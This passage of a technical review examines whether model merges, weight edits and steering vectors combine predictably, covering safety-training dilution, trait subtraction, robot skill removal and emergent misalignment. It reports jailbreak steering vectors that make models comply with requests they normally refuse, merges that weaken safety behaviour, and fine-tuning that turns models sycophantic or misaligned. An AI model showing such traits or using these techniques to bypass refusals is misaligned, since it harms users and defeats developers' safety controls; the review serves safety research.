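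1. Keep the largest changes in each task vector, typically 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive and negative changes across the task vectors, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign.

Suppose three updates change one weight by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4. A plain average gives +0.03, so the changes nearly cancel. TIES picks the positive sign, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, then averages the first two changes to get +0.25 and discards the third. Yadav and colleagues reported that TIES beat the best alternative by an average of 2.3 points on language tasks and 1.7 on vision tasks.

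*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which drops a random share p of each task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, the surviving tenth become ten times larger, so each linear layer's output stays the same on average. Two updates then overlap on only about 1% of the weights, which should leave them less room to interfere. But the merged update also stays the same on average, so DARE cannot remove a conflict already present in the plain sum. DARE also relies on the changes being small and highly redundant. Fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining changed them by around 0.03, and DARE then stopped working.

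Other methods, such as AdaMerging, learn how strongly to apply each update. They work only if some set of strengths gives a good result, since rescaling cannot change what an update does in a given direction. *AdaMMS* (2025) chooses the strength without labelled data, but searches only values up to 0.6 because larger ones often destroyed the merged model's ability to use language.

More selective methods identify the directions in which updates conflict. *CAT Merging* trims the conflict-prone components of task vectors. Crisostomi describes one method that reduces the overlap between the main directions of different tasks' updates, and another that picks the relevant directions for each input. The second method avoids a single fixed compromise, but it works only when the required skill can be identified from the input.

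Zhu and colleagues found that such properties of the weights failed to predict which new pairs of updates would interfere. They checked the angle between updates, the rate of sign conflicts and how much the two updates' main directions overlap in each layer. TIES may still help, because a method can improve a merge without removing interactions. The interaction ratio can't settle whether it does, because TIES shrinks the combined update to 40–70% of the plain sum. A prediction based on the plain sum therefore overshoots and makes TIES look worse than it is.

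### Whether merging dilutes safety training

Whether merged updates interfere with safety training depends partly on whether the shared starting model already had that training. If the starting model already refuses harmful requests, merging leaves its safety training in place and adds other updates on top. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), pairwise merges of task-tuned Llama 2 models complied with almost no harmful requests in tests without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

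If an update includes safety training, scaling the update down also weakens the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two instruction-tuned models with their base models. As the base model's share grew, the blends' scores on a test of toxic text fell towards those of the base models, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a blend adds no new risk, since the base model is already public. That is less reassuring for a developer who expects a safe product to stay safe after merging.

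Updates can also damage each other's safety effects. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that adding one misaligned model to a merge can make the merged model less safe. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

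A more recent experiment merges two kinds of safety training. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, on a scale of four levels, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weights of ½:

| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
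|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged with TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged with DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models still refused, but they could no longer grade accurately. Random guessing among four levels would be right 25% of the time, and they scored lower than that, so they must often have failed to give a usable grade, perhaps because they refused instead. Every merge would have passed a test that measured only refusals.

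Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to a difference in size between the two task vectors, because the refusal vector was four to five times longer in every layer. Opposing directions do not explain the loss, since the vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. TIES makes the size imbalance worse because it resolves sign conflicts in favor of the larger change, which was the refusal update in 73.5% of conflicts.

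To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, which matched the size of the grading data and made the update smaller. Grading still collapsed to 10.5% or less with three of the four merging methods. With DARE and TIES together it recovered to 20.0%, but refusal fell to 29.2%. The size of the update therefore seems to explain only part of the collapse.

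A rough calculation suggests that the effects were far from additive. The grading update alone nearly eliminated refusals. If each update at half strength had half its full effect in log-odds, and those effects added, the plain average would have refused about 20% of jailbreaks, but it refused 81%. The gap could come from an interaction or from effects that do not grow in proportion to strength. Testing each update alone at half strength would distinguish these explanations, and it takes little work for any merge that uses reduced coefficients.

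*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers combine automated scores, benchmarks and adversarial attacks to test the safety of merged models. These tests should also vary the prompt format. Zhu and colleagues did not measure compliance with harmful requests, so it is still unknown whether refusals also look more robust inside the training template.

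### Subtracting a trait from the weights

Subtracting a task vector to remove a trait usually requires fine-tuning a model to show that trait first. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, avoid this step. They collect answers with and without a trait, such as sycophancy, and take the difference s between the model's average activations on the two sets. They then turn s into a change to a weight matrix W:

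$$\Delta W = \bar{s}\,v^{\top}$$

Here s̄ is s rescaled to length 1, and v is a direction computed from W and the layer's average input. For an input x, the edit adds (v<sup>⊤</sup>x)s̄ times the chosen strength to the layer's output. By construction, v<sup>⊤</sup>x is positive for the average input, so adding ΔW pushes the output towards the trait and subtracting it pushes the output away. The size of this push depends on the input, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation.

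Perin and colleagues tested three traits in Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy and making up facts. They told the model to show each trait, and another language model scored its answers from 0 to 100. They chose the strength of each edit when adding it, then reversed its sign to remove the trait, without tuning the edit for removal.

| Trait | Before | Training-free edit | Fine-tuned task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
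|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| Making up facts | 97.5 | 1.9 | 26.0 | 3.3 |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 14.6 | 32.3 | 24.9 |

The last method also requires fine-tuning. Its result for made-up facts was excellent, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 68.3% to 64.2%, so someone who checked only the trait score and MMLU would have missed the loss in mathematical ability. The training-free edits improved both scores or kept them within half a point of the original, except that the edit against made-up facts lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's GSM8K score by about six points.

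The edits also changed traits they did not target. In Llama, subtracting the direction for made-up facts lowered the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. Both reductions were welcome, but they show that the directions do not control traits independently.

The effects were much smaller on tests that did not instruct the model to show the trait. Subtracting "evil" raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.5% on a test of moral judgement, and subtracting made-up facts raised it from 37.6% to 39.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The near-zero scores in the table are evidence that the model resists instructions to misbehave, but weaker evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

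Edits to the weights add exactly, but their effects on behaviour need not. Treating the judge's scores as percentages, we can predict the sycophancy score after several edits by adding the separate effects in log-odds:

| Directions subtracted | Predicted sycophancy | Actual sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and made-up facts | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Sycophancy and evil | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| All three | 0.3 | 1.9 |

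All three combinations had less effect than predicted. Subtracting "evil" lowered sycophancy by 21 points on its own but by only 1.5 points after the sycophancy edit, so these two edits are largely redundant. Differences between scores near zero matter little in practice, and the three edits together still suppressed every trait.

Fine-tuned task vectors combined much worse. Subtracting all three left the score for made-up facts at 44.7, compared with 26.0 after subtracting only the vector for that trait. Subtracting all three also reduced GSM8K accuracy to 32.9%. A developer who had tested each vector separately would not have expected either result.

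### Removing one skill from a robot

Side effects are easier to count when a model has distinct skills. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted task vectors from a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. After each subtraction, they tested all ten of the model's skills, such as opening a drawer.

Subtraction removed five skills while preserving a fair share of the others. It failed to remove three more, and in two further cases the robot lost every skill. Wang and colleagues then tuned the strength of the subtraction for the five successful cases and tested the robot from new starting positions. In each case, the robot failed all 20 attempts at the target skill, but its other skills kept an average of 52% of their original success rate, ranging from 78% down to 4% depending on the skill removed.

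The task vectors were nearly at right angles on average, as in the safety merge, and again this did not predict which skills would survive. The training loss did not predict it either, since an edit that ruined the robot's behaviour raised the loss less than an edit that worked. Small errors can accumulate over many actions, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. Removing two skills at once reduced the remaining ones to a 10% success rate, and after removing three or more, none of the remaining skills worked.

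Wang and colleagues compared subtraction with other methods for removing one unwanted skill. The success rate on the remaining nine skills was 73.9% after subtraction, 88.3% after a method that trains on data for both the unwanted and the wanted skills, and 95.6% after retraining without the unwanted skill. Subtraction needs no data at the time of removal, but it preserved the other skills less well than these two methods did.

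They also checked whether the skill was gone by training the edited model on it again. After 250 steps, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned the skill still failed every time. This result comes from one skill and one training run, but it suggests that subtraction had masked the skill and left most of what the model needed to perform it. The same test would be worth running on models with a subtracted trait, especially before releasing their weights, since anyone can fine-tune a model once the weights are released.

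## Whether steering vectors combine

Steering vectors change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A developer can therefore apply several at once, each at its own strength, and turn them off again. Combining them is only useful if a vector tuned on its own still works when others are active.

### Extracting and adding a vector

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as prompts with and without a request to be brief. The developer runs the model on both sets, records its activations h(x) at one layer and at the last token of each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other:

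$$v = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

Averaging over many prompts cancels most of the differences unrelated to the attribute. While the model writes its answer, the developer replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1 and α is the strength. The remaining layers then process the altered activation as usual.

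To combine two attributes, the developer adds α<sub>A</sub>v̂<sub>A</sub> + α<sub>B</sub>v̂<sub>B</sub>. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) points out that the order of the vectors makes no difference at a single layer. If the developer adds them at different layers, the layers in between process the first vector before the second is added.

### Why the effects might add

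Bigelow and colleagues derive their log-odds formula from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a weighted sum of directions d<sub>i</sub>, one for each concept, and that these directions are nearly at right angles. Suppose the log-odds that the model expresses concept i depend on the activation only through d<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>h. Adding m<sub>i</sub> units of d<sub>i</sub> and m<sub>j</sub> units of d<sub>j</sub> then changes those log-odds by

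$$m_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert^2 + m_j\, d_i^{\top} d_j$$

whatever the prompt was. If the directions are at right angles, the second term is zero and each vector controls only its own concept. If they overlap, steering towards concept j also moves concept i, but the expression has no product of m<sub>i</sub> and m<sub>j</sub>. Overlap by itself therefore causes side effects, not interactions. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a side effect of this kind, in which steering a model towards sadness also changed its measured belief in anger.

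*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gets a similar result for whole vocabularies in a simplified model. Steering with strength α multiplies each token z's probability by exp(αM(z)) before rescaling, where M(z) is the difference in the token's average log-probability between the two contrasting sets of contexts. Steering with two vectors would multiply the probability by both factors, which is equivalent to adding their effects on the logits.

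Tests of single vectors fit this picture within limits. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that log-odds changed linearly with steering strength between −3 and 3 for three harmful personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. *PERSONA* (2026) gave steered models a personality questionnaire and found that most trait scores rose in proportion to steering strength, with correlations above 0.9. The exception was dependability, where the vector's effect levelled off, perhaps because training had already made the model conscientious.

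The effects of two vectors may not add, even if each vector's effect is linear in its strength. *PERSONA* also reports predictable questionnaire scores after adding and subtracting vectors, which is more relevant, though a questionnaire is a narrow test of behaviour. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives near-additivity mathematically, but the result follows mostly from its assumption that trait scores respond linearly to small changes in the activations.

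### Why they might not

The layers after the steering point are not linear. Expanding an output f to second order in the activation gives the interaction between two vectors:

$$c_{12} \approx \alpha_A\,\alpha_B\;\hat v_A^{\top} H_f\,\hat v_B$$

Here H<sub>f</sub> contains the second derivatives of f with respect to the activation. Doubling both strengths doubles the first-order effects but quadruples the interaction, so two vectors can combine well at low strengths and badly at high ones. The formula also shows that vectors at right angles can still interact, because H<sub>f</sub> can have nonzero cross terms between their directions.

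Most transformers contain at least one source of such curvature, because they rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and is at right angles to both vectors, which are also at right angles to each other. After rescaling, the component along A is

$$\frac{\alpha_A}{\sqrt{1+\alpha_A^2+\alpha_B^2}}$$

Adding B reduces A's component by 4% (from 0.287 to 0.276) when both strengths are 0.3, and by 18% (from 0.71 to 0.58) when both are 1.

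Very strong steering also moves the activations outside the range they had in training. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula stopped working at large strengths, and that their vectors had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini, at any strength.

### Languages, jailbreaks and brevity

Early attempts to combine vectors had mixed results. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues summed several vectors for safety-related concepts at one layer in 2024, and the behaviours mostly interfered with each other. Stolfo and colleagues later combined two formatting constraints successfully by adding the vectors at different layers, but they tested this on one model and a small set of prompts.

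Kang and colleagues suspected that the failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, on three attributes: answering in a chosen language, complying with requests the model would normally refuse (the jailbreak attribute), and being concise. They tried four layers and five strengths for each attribute alone. Steering for language worked best at an early layer (layer 6 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and steering for the other two worked best nearer the middle (layer 14 in the same model).

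They then combined the vectors without retuning them. They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its success on every attribute and the relevance of its answers, so failing on any of these lowered the score sharply. For comparison, they asked for the same attributes in the prompt.

| Attributes combined | Average result compared with prompting |
|---|---|
| Language and jailbreak | Better in all four models |
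| Language and conciseness | Generally worse, and less consistent across languages |
| All three | Better in all four models, but the least consistent |

So settings found for single vectors often remain usable in combination. The comparison with prompting is weaker evidence about additivity, because the models often refused when the prompt asked for the jailbreak attribute. A steered model could lose part of each vector's effect and still outscore a prompted one. Comparing the combined score with the score for language steering alone is a closer test. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the jailbreak vector lowered the language steering score only for German and Russian.

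Kang and colleagues propose that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles. The language and jailbreak vectors met this condition, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. But both vectors in the second pair were added at earlier layers, so the overlap may not explain why they combined poorly. In the three-way test, the jailbreak and conciseness vectors also shared a layer, so sharing a layer does not always ruin a combination.

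### Strengths that depend on the context

A larger test found much worse results for fixed strengths. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, studied nine models with 2 to 14 billion weights, nine languages and 14 behavioural directions, such as formal, informal, truthful and deceptive. They steered at every layer instead of one, which gives the vectors more chances to interact.

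They compared fixed strengths with gates. A gate sets the strength at each layer from the current activation,

$$\alpha_\ell = w_\ell^{\top} h_\ell + b_\ell$$

while the steering direction stays the same. Training a gate took 60 example answers and 32 steps. For pairs, Gurgurov and colleagues either combined two gates they had trained separately or continued training them together, with both vectors active. The scores are again harmonic means, out of 100:

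| Method | One attribute | Language and behaviour together |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Fixed strengths | 74.8 | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 84.1 | 64.8 |
| Second gate adapted to the first | – | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | – | 82.5 |

The scoring method explains very little of the drop from 74.8 to 49.6. If each language and behaviour had kept its average score from the single tests, the harmonic means for the pairs would have averaged roughly 73. The drop varied by language. At fixed strengths, pairs with English scored 70.6 and pairs with Arabic scored 26.5, although Arabic alone had scored 64.1.

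The separately trained gates failed for a similar reason. Each had learned to respond to activations that only its own vector had changed, but when the vectors were combined, the other vector had changed the activations too. Training the gates together fixed most of the problem without changing any direction, so the directions could produce the combined behaviour at suitable strengths. But the right strength for one attribute then depended on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates had the same sign 71% of the time when trained separately and 39% when trained together.

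The directions had low cosine similarity. This weakens Kang and colleagues' proposal, at least as a sufficient condition, and agrees with the results for merged models, where the angle between updates did not predict interference.

Combining vectors also damaged the models' general abilities. Gurgurov and colleagues measured accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, averaged over two Llama models:

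| Steering | One vector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 62.3% | 41.6% | 39.2% |
| Gates (trained together for two or three) | 68.1% | 63.9% | 61.2% |

Accuracy was 70.7% without steering. One vector at a fixed strength lowered it by 8.4 points on average, and two lowered it by 29.1, far more than twice as much. The third vector seems to do little further harm only because accuracy was already close to the roughly 31% expected from guessing.

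### Forecasting what training data will do

A trait direction can also be used to judge training data. Runjin Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), projected fine-tuning datasets onto directions for traits such as sycophancy to predict how training would shift each trait. In its simplest form, the forecast for a dataset D of n examples is

$$s(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q^{\top} a(x_i)$$

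where q is the trait direction and a(x<sub>i</sub>) is the model's activation on example i. Vector Filter, the fast method for scoring single examples, uses the same projection.

The forecast is additive across examples by construction. If a share w of a mixture comes from dataset A and the rest from B, its score is w·s(A) + (1 − w)·s(B). The score therefore misses effects that depend on combinations of examples or on thresholds. The trait itself need not be additive, because the curve relating it to the score can have any shape.

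Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, turned this kind of average into a steering vector. They averaged an untrained model's activations over a dataset, added the average to its activations while it answered test questions, and took the result as a forecast of what fine-tuning would do. "Untrained" here means not yet fine-tuned on that dataset. The datasets never mentioned their targets but were designed to make a model favour them, as in subliminal learning. These are the shares of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target as its favourite:

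| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, even in log-odds (a predicted rise of 1.0 against an actual rise of 6.4). The forecast for New York had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the preference for New York to 0.8%, so the forecast missed a general effect of fine-tuning, not one specific to the dataset. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it would be if the strength had to be chosen in advance.

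The Reagan data show that an average doesn't reflect how many examples went into it. At the same strength, the forecast was 15.6% from four examples and 16.6% from 256. The method therefore needs only a few examples, but its forecast hardly depends on how much data the developer will train on, while the effect of training usually does. Raising the strength could not make up for this, because the model began to produce nonsense at a strength of 3.

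Wang and colleagues did not try mixtures of ordinary and biased data, which would be the hardest test of the additive average. In the insecure-code mixtures, for example, the rate of misaligned answers to coding prompts was far from proportional to the share of bad data.

These forecasts also depend on a direction keeping its meaning through later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested this by extracting directions from OLMo 3 at different points in pretraining and using them to steer the later fine-tuned model. For one trait, directions from the halfway point onwards had a clear effect, while those from the first fifth of pretraining had no significant effect.

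### Equal steps in strength, unequal steps in behaviour

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives a detailed curve of effect against strength for a single direction. The study had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. The study then added the main direction of this difference at three middle layers of the same model, without fine-tuning it. A strength of 0.10 means the added vector is 10% as long as a typical activation.

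| Strength | Misaligned answers | Log-odds | Average alignment score | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | – | 94.0 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | −5.8 | 90.9 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | −2.8 | 79.9 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | −1.4 | 61.5 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | −0.2 | 38.8 | 98.1% |

Each step added the same amount to the activations, but the share of misaligned answers rose by 0.3, 5.3, 14.2 and 25.6 percentage points. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. A cutoff like this can create a sudden rise on its own, but it doesn't fully explain this one, because the average score also fell faster with each step.

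The upper part of the curve is nearly straight in log-odds, with steps of 1.4 and 1.2, much as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. The step before them is 3.0, but it starts from a rate of 0.3%, or about two of the 700 answers, so its size is very uncertain.

The table also contains a sham combination, like the single chemical split into two doses. Suppose two developers each add the same direction at a strength of 0.15. Either addition alone gives 0.3% misaligned answers, but both together give 45.4%. The activations add exactly, so the large interaction in behaviour comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

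Beyond this range, the model became less coherent, and at a strength of 0.50 only 4.7% of its answers were coherent. Most of those were misaligned, but the overall misalignment rate fell because incoherent answers do not count as misaligned. If an evaluation had reported only this rate, readers could have wrongly concluded that stronger steering made the model safer.

Removing the direction was not the reverse of adding it. In a model already fine-tuned on bad advice, deleting the component of the activations that lies in the extracted subspace reduced misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%. Either the trained behaviour also depends on activations outside this subspace, or deletion after fine-tuning is a weaker intervention. Deleting the same component throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. All of these results come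 from one model.

### Traits as independent dials

A monitor can measure a trait from the projection q<sup>⊤</sup>h, and a correction can subtract some of q. Using a set of such directions as independent controls assumes that adjusting one does not affect the others and that each step has a predictable effect.

Even a small side effect can matter where a curve is steep. Suppose a vector for a friendlier style has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the persona direction, and that only the shared component affects misalignment. Adding the style vector at a strength of 0.10 moves the activations by 0.05 along the persona direction. This would raise misalignment by 0.3 points if the activations were already at 0.10 on the persona scale, but by about 26 points if they were at 0.25. The similarity of 0.5 is invented, but the study found that its persona and style subspaces overlapped far more than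 random ones would.

The same trait in different subjects is not independent either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. The rates were related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the probit, a scale that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100 much as log-odds do. Across models and training settings, one line explained about 90% or more of the variation for each of 14 pairs of subjects. With an invented intercept of −1 and slope of 0.5, raising unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% would raise unsafe advice about home repairs from 16% to 31%.

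This link helps with monitoring, because a test in one subject can be used to predict behaviour in another. The predictions are less reliable for a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. The link also makes selective correction harder. Changing the learning rate or the amount of training mostly moved models along the same line, so it reduced unsafe advice elsewhere only by weakening what the model learned in the training subject. Updating only the last three layers weakened the link for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy. Steering at later layers did not have this effect.

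Corrections during training can also fail to suppress a trait, or can strengthen it. The persona-subspace study reports that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction, the model learned the same trait through other directions. It also cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which steering away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misaligned answers from 24% to 51%.

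Developers who want to apply several corrections at once should therefore tune and test them together. For each pair, they need results with neither vector, with each one alone and with both, at the strengths they plan to use. They should measure the two target traits, the other monitored traits, coherence and general knowledge. Testing a few strengths just above the planned ones would show whether a steep part of the curve is close.

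They should also vary the prompt, because a correction's effect can be additive and still be too weak. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering and examples in the prompt contribute separately to the log-odds of a trait. If the log-odds start at −4 and N examples of the trait add ½√N, the trait becomes more likely than not after 64 examples. Steering that subtracts 2 from the log-odds raises that number to 144, but a long prompt can contain more examples than that.
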